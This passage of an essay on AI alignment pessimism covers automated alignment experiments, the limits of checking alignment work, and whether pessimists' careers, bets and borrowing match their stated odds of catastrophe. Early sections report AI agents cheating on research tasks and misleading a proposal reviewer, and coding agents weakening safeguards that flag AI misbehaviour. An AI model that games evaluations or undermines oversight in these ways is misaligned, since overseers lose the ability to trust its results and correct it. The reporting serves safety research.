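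In the test closest to a pessimist's concern, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet was working to raise the score on that same audit, and the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Nobody has tried this across a gap like the one between people and a superintelligence.

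Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. The researchers point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

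They also expect automated alignment research to slow down as the faults get harder. Their agents could test a method after 30 minutes of training on one chip, but some faults may appear only when a model works for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the example of eleven days and six months, speeding up alignment 50 times and everything else 100 times would lengthen the necessary pause to about a year.

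### Christiano's hope that AI will find the answer

Christiano was less hopeful in November than these results might suggest, and he gives no single current approach better than even odds. As Patel summarises his view, better grading and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution for superintelligence while AI is rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can.

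Several approaches together might do better than any one alone. If four approaches each had an independent 30% chance of working, there would be a 76% chance that at least one worked. But somebody would still have to know which one, because a company that chose among the four at random would have only a 30% chance of choosing one that worked.

Christiano also thinks that slowing down during this period would be "very costly and painful". If a company built a very powerful system and held it back, somebody might steal it or the methods for building it, which is partly why he wants a pause now. This risk complicates the case for saving a delay until the end. For research, a month at the end may be worth eight years earlier on, but a company with poor security may not be able to delay that long.

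### Why people may be unable to check the answer

A mathematician doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because software such as Lean can check it. Pessimists argue that nobody can check an alignment scheme for a superintelligence in this way. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* wrote that people could not verify clever schemes by "testing them on AIs too stupid to kill us". People would therefore have to rely on the judgement of the AI that proposed the scheme, so they would need to have aligned that AI already.

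Yudkowsky debated the point with Irving in August. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving indicated strong disagreement. Yet Irving had helped write one of the most detailed accounts of what could go wrong with automated alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that automating alignment research could end in catastrophe even if the AI systems doing the research never try to sabotage it.

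The argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. AI trained on people's judgements of such tasks learns to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test for hidden scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

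For a rough estimate of the effect, take again the judge who accepts 70% of sound solutions and 20% of unsound ones, when only one in ten is sound. Suppose that AI agents reword each rejected proposal and resubmit it, up to ten tries in all, without making any unsound proposal sound. If the tries are independent, she accepts nearly all of the sound proposals and 89% of the unsound ones. Only 11% of what she accepts is then sound, compared with 28% before and 10% if she had accepted everything. Limiting the number of tries would help, but Wen and colleagues found that a limit reduced cheating only when it was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

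Even correct research can mislead people who combine it badly. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots.

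The plan also has to succeed many times, because each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%. Smaller steps between generations make each assessment easier but require more assessments.

Deliberate sabotage would add to these problems, and current agents sometimes interfere with oversight. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour.

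An optimist in the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* rejects the premise that people get only one try at alignment. He expects progress to be smooth enough that no new model gains a decisive advantage, so developers can learn from a misaligned model as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. This answer is good if capability rises slowly, but weaker if AI does the research, because a hundredfold speed-up would compress a year of progress into less than four days, leaving people little time to study one failure before the next model arrived.

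### Which alignment problems have checkable answers

The objection applies to some parts of alignment much more than to others:

| Problem | What people can check before deployment | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about agents or learning | Every step of the proof | Whether the definitions fit a real AI |
| Reduce a known fault, such as sycophancy | Scores on hidden benchmarks | Whether the fault returns in situations nobody tested |
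| Train a strong model with a weak supervisor | Results on questions with known answers | Results on questions that no person can answer |
| Find new faults | Any fault that somebody can reproduce | Whether any faults remain |
| Detect scheming | Success on models that people made to scheme | Success on a model that learned to scheme by itself |
| Decide whether a superintelligence is safe to build | Individual pieces of evidence | Whether the evidence is enough |

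AI has made its clearest progress on the parts of the first three problems that people can check. GPT-6 Astra's improvement to Kosoy and Pathak's bound belongs in the first row, and people had already chosen the definitions. Whether everyone lives depends on the problem in the last row, which the experiments on automated research barely address.

The fourth row is more encouraging for a pessimist. One convincing example may be enough to show that a model is dangerous, while showing that it is safe requires a judgement about how it would behave in every situation nobody has tested. Automated researchers could therefore become good at finding evidence of danger well before anyone can trust them to judge that it is safe to continue. That evidence could support a pause, so people who want one may have as much use for automated researchers as AI companies do.

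### How much the uncheckable part slows the rest

Suppose that AI does the checkable part of fifty years' research a hundred times as fast, and that people do the rest at their present speed. If *f* is the share that people have to do, the total time in years is

50 × [(1 − *f*)/100 + *f*]

| Share that needs human judgement | Time for the whole |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 1% | 1 year |
| 10% | 5.5 years |
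| 50% | 25 years |

A six-month pause is too short if even 1% of the work has to wait for people. Once that share, *f*, reaches 10%, making AI faster hardly helps, because human work takes up five of the 5.5 years. A company in a hurry could let AI make the remaining judgements, but it would then be trusting AI on the questions where nobody can catch its mistakes.

This adds to the case for starting early on whatever AI will be slowest to take over. If 10% of the work needs human judgement and people finish half of that part before the fast period begins, they save two and a half years. The same effort spent on work that AI could do would save about nine days. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude from their own experiment that the main constraint is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

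Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to test how far people can trust AI with the harder judgements. Researchers could give agents the notes of a finished project whose outcome the agents don't know, and see whether they reach the right conclusion. They could ask people without expertise to supervise work that an expert can grade, which imitates the position of experts supervising a superintelligence. Or one team could tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. Success would not satisfy a near-certain pessimist, because none of these tests involves a superintelligence, but failure should worry everyone else, because it would mean that people can't rely on AI's judgement even where somebody knows the answer.

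## Whether pessimists' choices fit their stated probabilities

Many people who call alignment nearly hopeless have spent years working on it, and some critics suspect that they don't believe their own figures. A person who chooses a research career gives up pay, security and other chances to do good. The critics argue that hardly anyone would do that for a project with a 1% chance of success, and that what people do is better evidence of their beliefs than what they tell a reporter. They conclude that pessimists who stay in alignment research must privately think the odds are much better than 1%. If the critics are right, there may be few real near-certain pessimists to advise.

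### What a career choice reveals

The charge relies on revealed preference, the economists' term for inferring what people want from what they choose. A shopper who buys apples when pears cost the same presumably prefers apples. Theorists can work out a person's probabilities as well as her preferences if they observe many of her choices between gambles and make strong assumptions about her consistency, but a single choice shows only that she ranked one option above another.

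Her ranking depends on what her work adds, not on whether the project will probably succeed. Take the researcher from earlier sections who could add 0.001 bits to humanity's odds or save 300 lives by donating to malaria prevention. If *p* is the chance of success, research saves more expected lives when

0.001 × ln 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × 8 billion > 300

This holds for almost any *p* above about 1 in 18,000. If she cares only about expected lives, her decision to stay shows that she thinks *p* is higher than that, but not whether she thinks it is 1% or 50%. A choice between research and campaigning tells us even less about *p*, because the slope of the success curve multiplies the value of both.

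*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* applies similar reasoning to the institute. Its author at first found it absurd to campaign for a halt while thinking doom about 99% likely, but came to see campaigning as the least doomed option. A commenter added that p(doom) is only one influence on which policy a person supports. Someone with a high p(doom) may think governments would make things worse, while someone with a low p(doom) may still want governments to end the race.

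### How far staying should change an observer's mind

Staying is still some evidence, because people who think the odds are better are probably more likely to stay. Suppose an observer meets a researcher who puts the chance of failure at 99%. He thinks it equally likely that she means it and that her real figure is 80%. He guesses that half of true 99% pessimists would stay in research, and that four fifths of 80% pessimists would. If she stays, then

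P(she means 99%, given that she stays) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38

His confidence in her sincerity falls from 50% to 38%, which is a small change for a decision that shaped her whole working life. The result depends on his guess about true pessimists:

| Share of true 99% pessimists who would stay | Chance that someone who stays means 99% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 38% |
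| 20% | 20% |
| 4% | 5% |

The critics' argument works only if something like the last row is right. It might be right if people avoided projects that will probably fail, but many people campaign for parties that never win or study diseases that nobody expects to cure soon. The result also depends on how sure the observer was beforehand that she means her figure. If she has given friends and strangers the same figure for years, he might start out 90% sure, and her staying would lower this only to 85%.

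If only 4% of people who truly put the chance of failure at 99% stay in the field, surveys of working researchers miss nearly all of them. In a field that started with equal numbers of people at 99% and 80%, losing 96% of the first group would lower the average estimate from 89.5% to about 81%. A critic who believes that most true pessimists leave therefore can't also treat the field's more moderate average as good evidence against the pessimists.

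### Other reasons to stay

Several motives could keep a sincere pessimist in research, and they predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What an observer should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Research is what she does best | She moves if a campaign offers work that suits her equally well |
| She enjoys it | She prefers interesting problems to urgent ones, and stays even if someone shows that her work is useless |
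| She feels a duty to try | She continues when the work becomes dull, and feels guilty about stopping |
| She gives weight to other people's judgement | She gives a higher chance of success when asked to allow for their views, and changes her plans when they change their minds |
| She overstates the danger for effect | She gives a lower risk in anonymous surveys or when she has money at stake |

Only the explanation in the last row would mean she is insincere. Several explanations may apply at once, and few people could say how much each contributes to their own decision.

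In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky expressed something like duty. He wrote that he would not have wanted to die without trying, or for Earth to die without anyone trying. He also gave a practical reason for MIRI's early work: nobody could know whether a serious effort would be enough until somebody made one. That reason is strongest for the first people to work on a problem and weakens as more attempts fail.

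Yudkowsky is also the obvious person to suspect of stating figures for effect. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that Yudkowsky, when they first met, gave the reporter a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. But in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky complained that such numbers serve as "some sort of weird astrological sign" and said they are only rough log odds. In log odds, 99% and 99.5% differ by about one bit, so the extra half point may mean very little to someone who thinks in those units.

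In his 2022 post, he also rejected lying about humanity's chances, whether to keep people calm or to raise money. He argued that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said. Someone who exaggerated might condemn lying too, but someone who only wanted attention would have had little reason to spend years objecting to the numbers that brought them attention.

### Two honest figures from one person

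A person can also hold two probabilities without contradiction. One comes from her own model of the problem, and the other, her all-things-considered view, allows for the chance that people who disagree with her are right. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, calculates both. He estimated the chance of each way that humanity might escape disaster, and his own model gave a 42% chance of doom. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, gave a median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. Robins decided to give them 60% of the weight:

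0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.4%

A year earlier he had reduced a similar figure, 37.5%, to 3.4%, and he now thinks he discounted it far too heavily. He concedes that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged log odds instead of probabilities, which would have given about 5%. The second figure therefore depends heavily on a choice for which there is no accepted rule.

Now take a pessimist whose own model gives alignment a 1% chance. She gives 20% of the weight to colleagues who put it at 70%, so her all-things-considered figure is

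0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 70% = 14.8%

A pessimist could honestly tell an interviewer that the chance of success is 1%, based on her own model, and choose her career using the 15% from her mixed view. One bit of progress raises the chance of success by about 3.3 percentage points on the mixed view, compared with one point on her own model. She would then be acting on better odds than she states, as her critics say, but this wouldn't make her insincere.

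There is also a case for a researcher using her own model to choose a project. If every researcher acted on the same average of everyone's opinions, they would crowd into the few projects it favoured. But whether to work on alignment at all depends on whether success is possible, and other people's opinions are evidence about that.

This explanation doesn't fit Yudkowsky very well. His 2022 post mocks readers who feel obliged to mix his opinion with everyone else's, and nothing in it suggests he does much of this himself. The explanation probably fits less prominent pessimists better, especially those who disagree with colleagues they respect.

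### Whether Yudkowsky works as his figures suggest

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree. He was now taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard". He explained that some periods matter more than others because the same effort raises the chance of success by more.

Someone who sincerely believed in the curve would reduce her effort, but "a little less" looks like an oddly small reduction. The slope at 1% is about a twenty-fifth of the slope at 50%, so someone who reduced her effort in proportion would go from a fifty-hour week to a two-hour one.

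Effort need not fall in proportion to the probability of success. Another hour is worth working as long as it does more good than whatever the person gives up for it, and the stakes may be high enough to justify nearly full effort at both 50% and 1%. In the earlier example, a career at 1% saved an expected 55,000 lives, or about two lives for every three of its 80,000 working hours. A person who believed this would cut back mainly to avoid exhaustion, and exhaustion is part of what Yudkowsky described. His reduced effort is therefore consistent with his stated pessimism but is weak evidence that he holds it.

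In the same post, Yudkowsky argued against the desperate acts that some people expect from a true believer. He thinks extreme or unethical acts would not save the world, so a very low chance of survival gives him no reason to commit them. He added that he would not give up his ethics for a plan that was going to fail anyway. A pessimist who obeys the law and tells the truth is therefore acting in line with Yudkowsky's argument.

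### A move from campaigning to theory

One of MIRI's campaigners moved into research while the institute was shifting its effort from research to campaigning. This person had run MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half and then helped Yudkowsky write, edit and launch *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They left on good terms around 1 January 2026, the day they began full-time work on alignment theory with John Wentworth. Much of the work so far has been study, and the plan for the year includes writing down ideas that Wentworth had never properly explained.

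They gave mostly personal reasons. They had too little to do after the book came out, and had always been better suited to mathematical problems than to public communication. They also reminded a surprised reader that ending a halt would require a technical solution.

An observer would probably infer the wrong credence from this move, because it suggests confidence in alignment research even though each of the reasons for it would apply whether the chance was 1% or 40%. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* was written by another pessimist, who was moving in the opposite direction. In both cases it would help more to know what else the person could have done, and how well.

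### Bets on the end of the world

A bet puts money behind a stated belief, but a pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on extinction can't collect. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan avoids this problem by paying first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if ordinary humans are still on the Earth's surface then.

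Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky is in effect a loan to Yudkowsky at 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan sees it mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay below that. It reveals little about Yudkowsky's beliefs. Anyone who can borrow from a bank at 2% above inflation should do that instead, whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 99%, because a bank can't collect after extinction either. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and according to the terms, Yudkowsky was also trying to use that winning streak to keep the world from ending.

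In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announces a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation in 2030. Because less than four years remained, the implied interest rate is at least 19% a year above inflation. A reader wondered why pessimists don't bet much more. One good reason is that this is a terrible rate for anyone who can borrow elsewhere.

People bet more money when both sides expect to be alive to settle. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August, in which William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%.

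A near-certain pessimist might refuse a bet on AI-driven growth even if she expects superintelligence by 2028, because she can win only if the growth appears before everyone dies. Such bets can test her views on the speed of AI progress, but not her views on alignment.

### Borrowing and saving

Caplan's more serious criticism, which doesn't require a special bet, is that pessimists who took their view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the last years. He has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

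A simple model shows when he is right. Suppose that a person earns the same amount now and later, can borrow without interest, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of her spending. If *s* is her chance of being alive to repay, she should borrow

(1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*)

of her later income:

| Chance of being alive to repay | Share of later income to borrow |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 33% |
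| 5% | 90% |
| 1% | 98% |

Pessimists can be nearly certain of catastrophe without being sure when it will come. They therefore need not act like someone who is 99% sure of dying before her debts fall due, who should spend nearly everything she can borrow. Soares thinks it only somewhat more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, which puts him close to the second row. He has also acted on his beliefs to some extent, since he has not added to his 401(k), an American retirement account, in a decade, according to the headline of Gioino's article.

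Borrowing a third of one's future income is harder than stopping pension contributions, because banks lend large sums mainly against houses and require repayments to start at once. A pessimist may also prefer to spend money on preventing the catastrophe. In an earlier and larger bet with Colbourn, the sceptic sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports.

Other people who came to expect AGI soon have described more modest changes. One was still saving for retirement but spent more freely, held more parties and donated only to extinction-risk work. Another spent two thirds of his time working on the other side of the country from his wife and child, which he said he would not do if he expected AGI to be decades away. People might well live like this if they take a forecast seriously but think it could easily be wrong.

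### Interest rates as a test of belief

If enough people expected extinction, their borrowing and saving would affect the whole economy. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that long-term interest rates should then be high. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In a simple version of the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

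*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *h*

where *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 13%, because people would see less point in saving.

Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low in early 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates don't show that the pessimists are insincere, because they own too little of the world's wealth for their beliefs to affect rates much. But if they thought the market was wrong, they had a chance to borrow for decades at low rates, so Caplan's criticism applies here too.

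A high rate would not prove that investors had become pessimists either, because people who expect AI to make everyone rich also push it up. In the example above, growth of 30% a year with no risk of extinction would raise the rate to 31%. Real interest rates surged in the first half of the 2020s, but economists have several explanations. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) discuss AI among other influences that US Federal Reserve officials have debated, such as tariffs, which one governor thought were pulling rates down.

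Good news about AI could even lower some interest rates. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* points out that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. It estimates that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points, if markets fully priced it in. So for now it seems hopeless to infer from interest rates how many investors expect extinction.

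### Surveys of risk and work

A more direct method is to ask people what risk they see and what work they do. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, released the anonymised answers along with the kind of work each person did. They can be compared as follows:

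| Work the person had done a lot of | People | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research only | 26 | 35% |
| Governance or strategy research only | 10 | 16.5% |

Technical researchers gave a higher median risk than the other respondents, whereas one would expect a lower one if pessimism drove people out of technical research. Leaving out those who gave MIRI as their employer lowers the technical researchers' median only to 30%. Of the five people who put the risk at 90% or more, three had done a lot of technical research, including one who had also worked on governance.

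The survey used a small sample of volunteers from before MIRI changed course, and its question covers outcomes much milder than extinction. It also can't show whether pessimism leads people into technical research or technical research makes them pessimistic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of all the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers know these ideas well, which could explain both their worry and their choice of work.

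The 2021 survey answers also bear on whether pessimists exaggerate. The two most pessimistic MIRI respondents had no reason to think their answers would impress anyone, since Bensinger removed names before publication. Social pressure can also push figures down. A commenter on the survey results noticed that he had unintentionally given unusually low chances of advanced AI within ten years when talking to people he thought a high estimate would put off.

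Another respondent wrote that a change of mood could easily move their answer by tens of percentage points. The critics assume that each person who publicly states a probability also has a private estimate that they act on. Some researchers may have no such estimate, only a strong sense that the problem is important and that too few people are working on it. A survey that recorded researchers' estimates and then tracked their careers for several years would show whether the most pessimistic are more likely to leave technical research.
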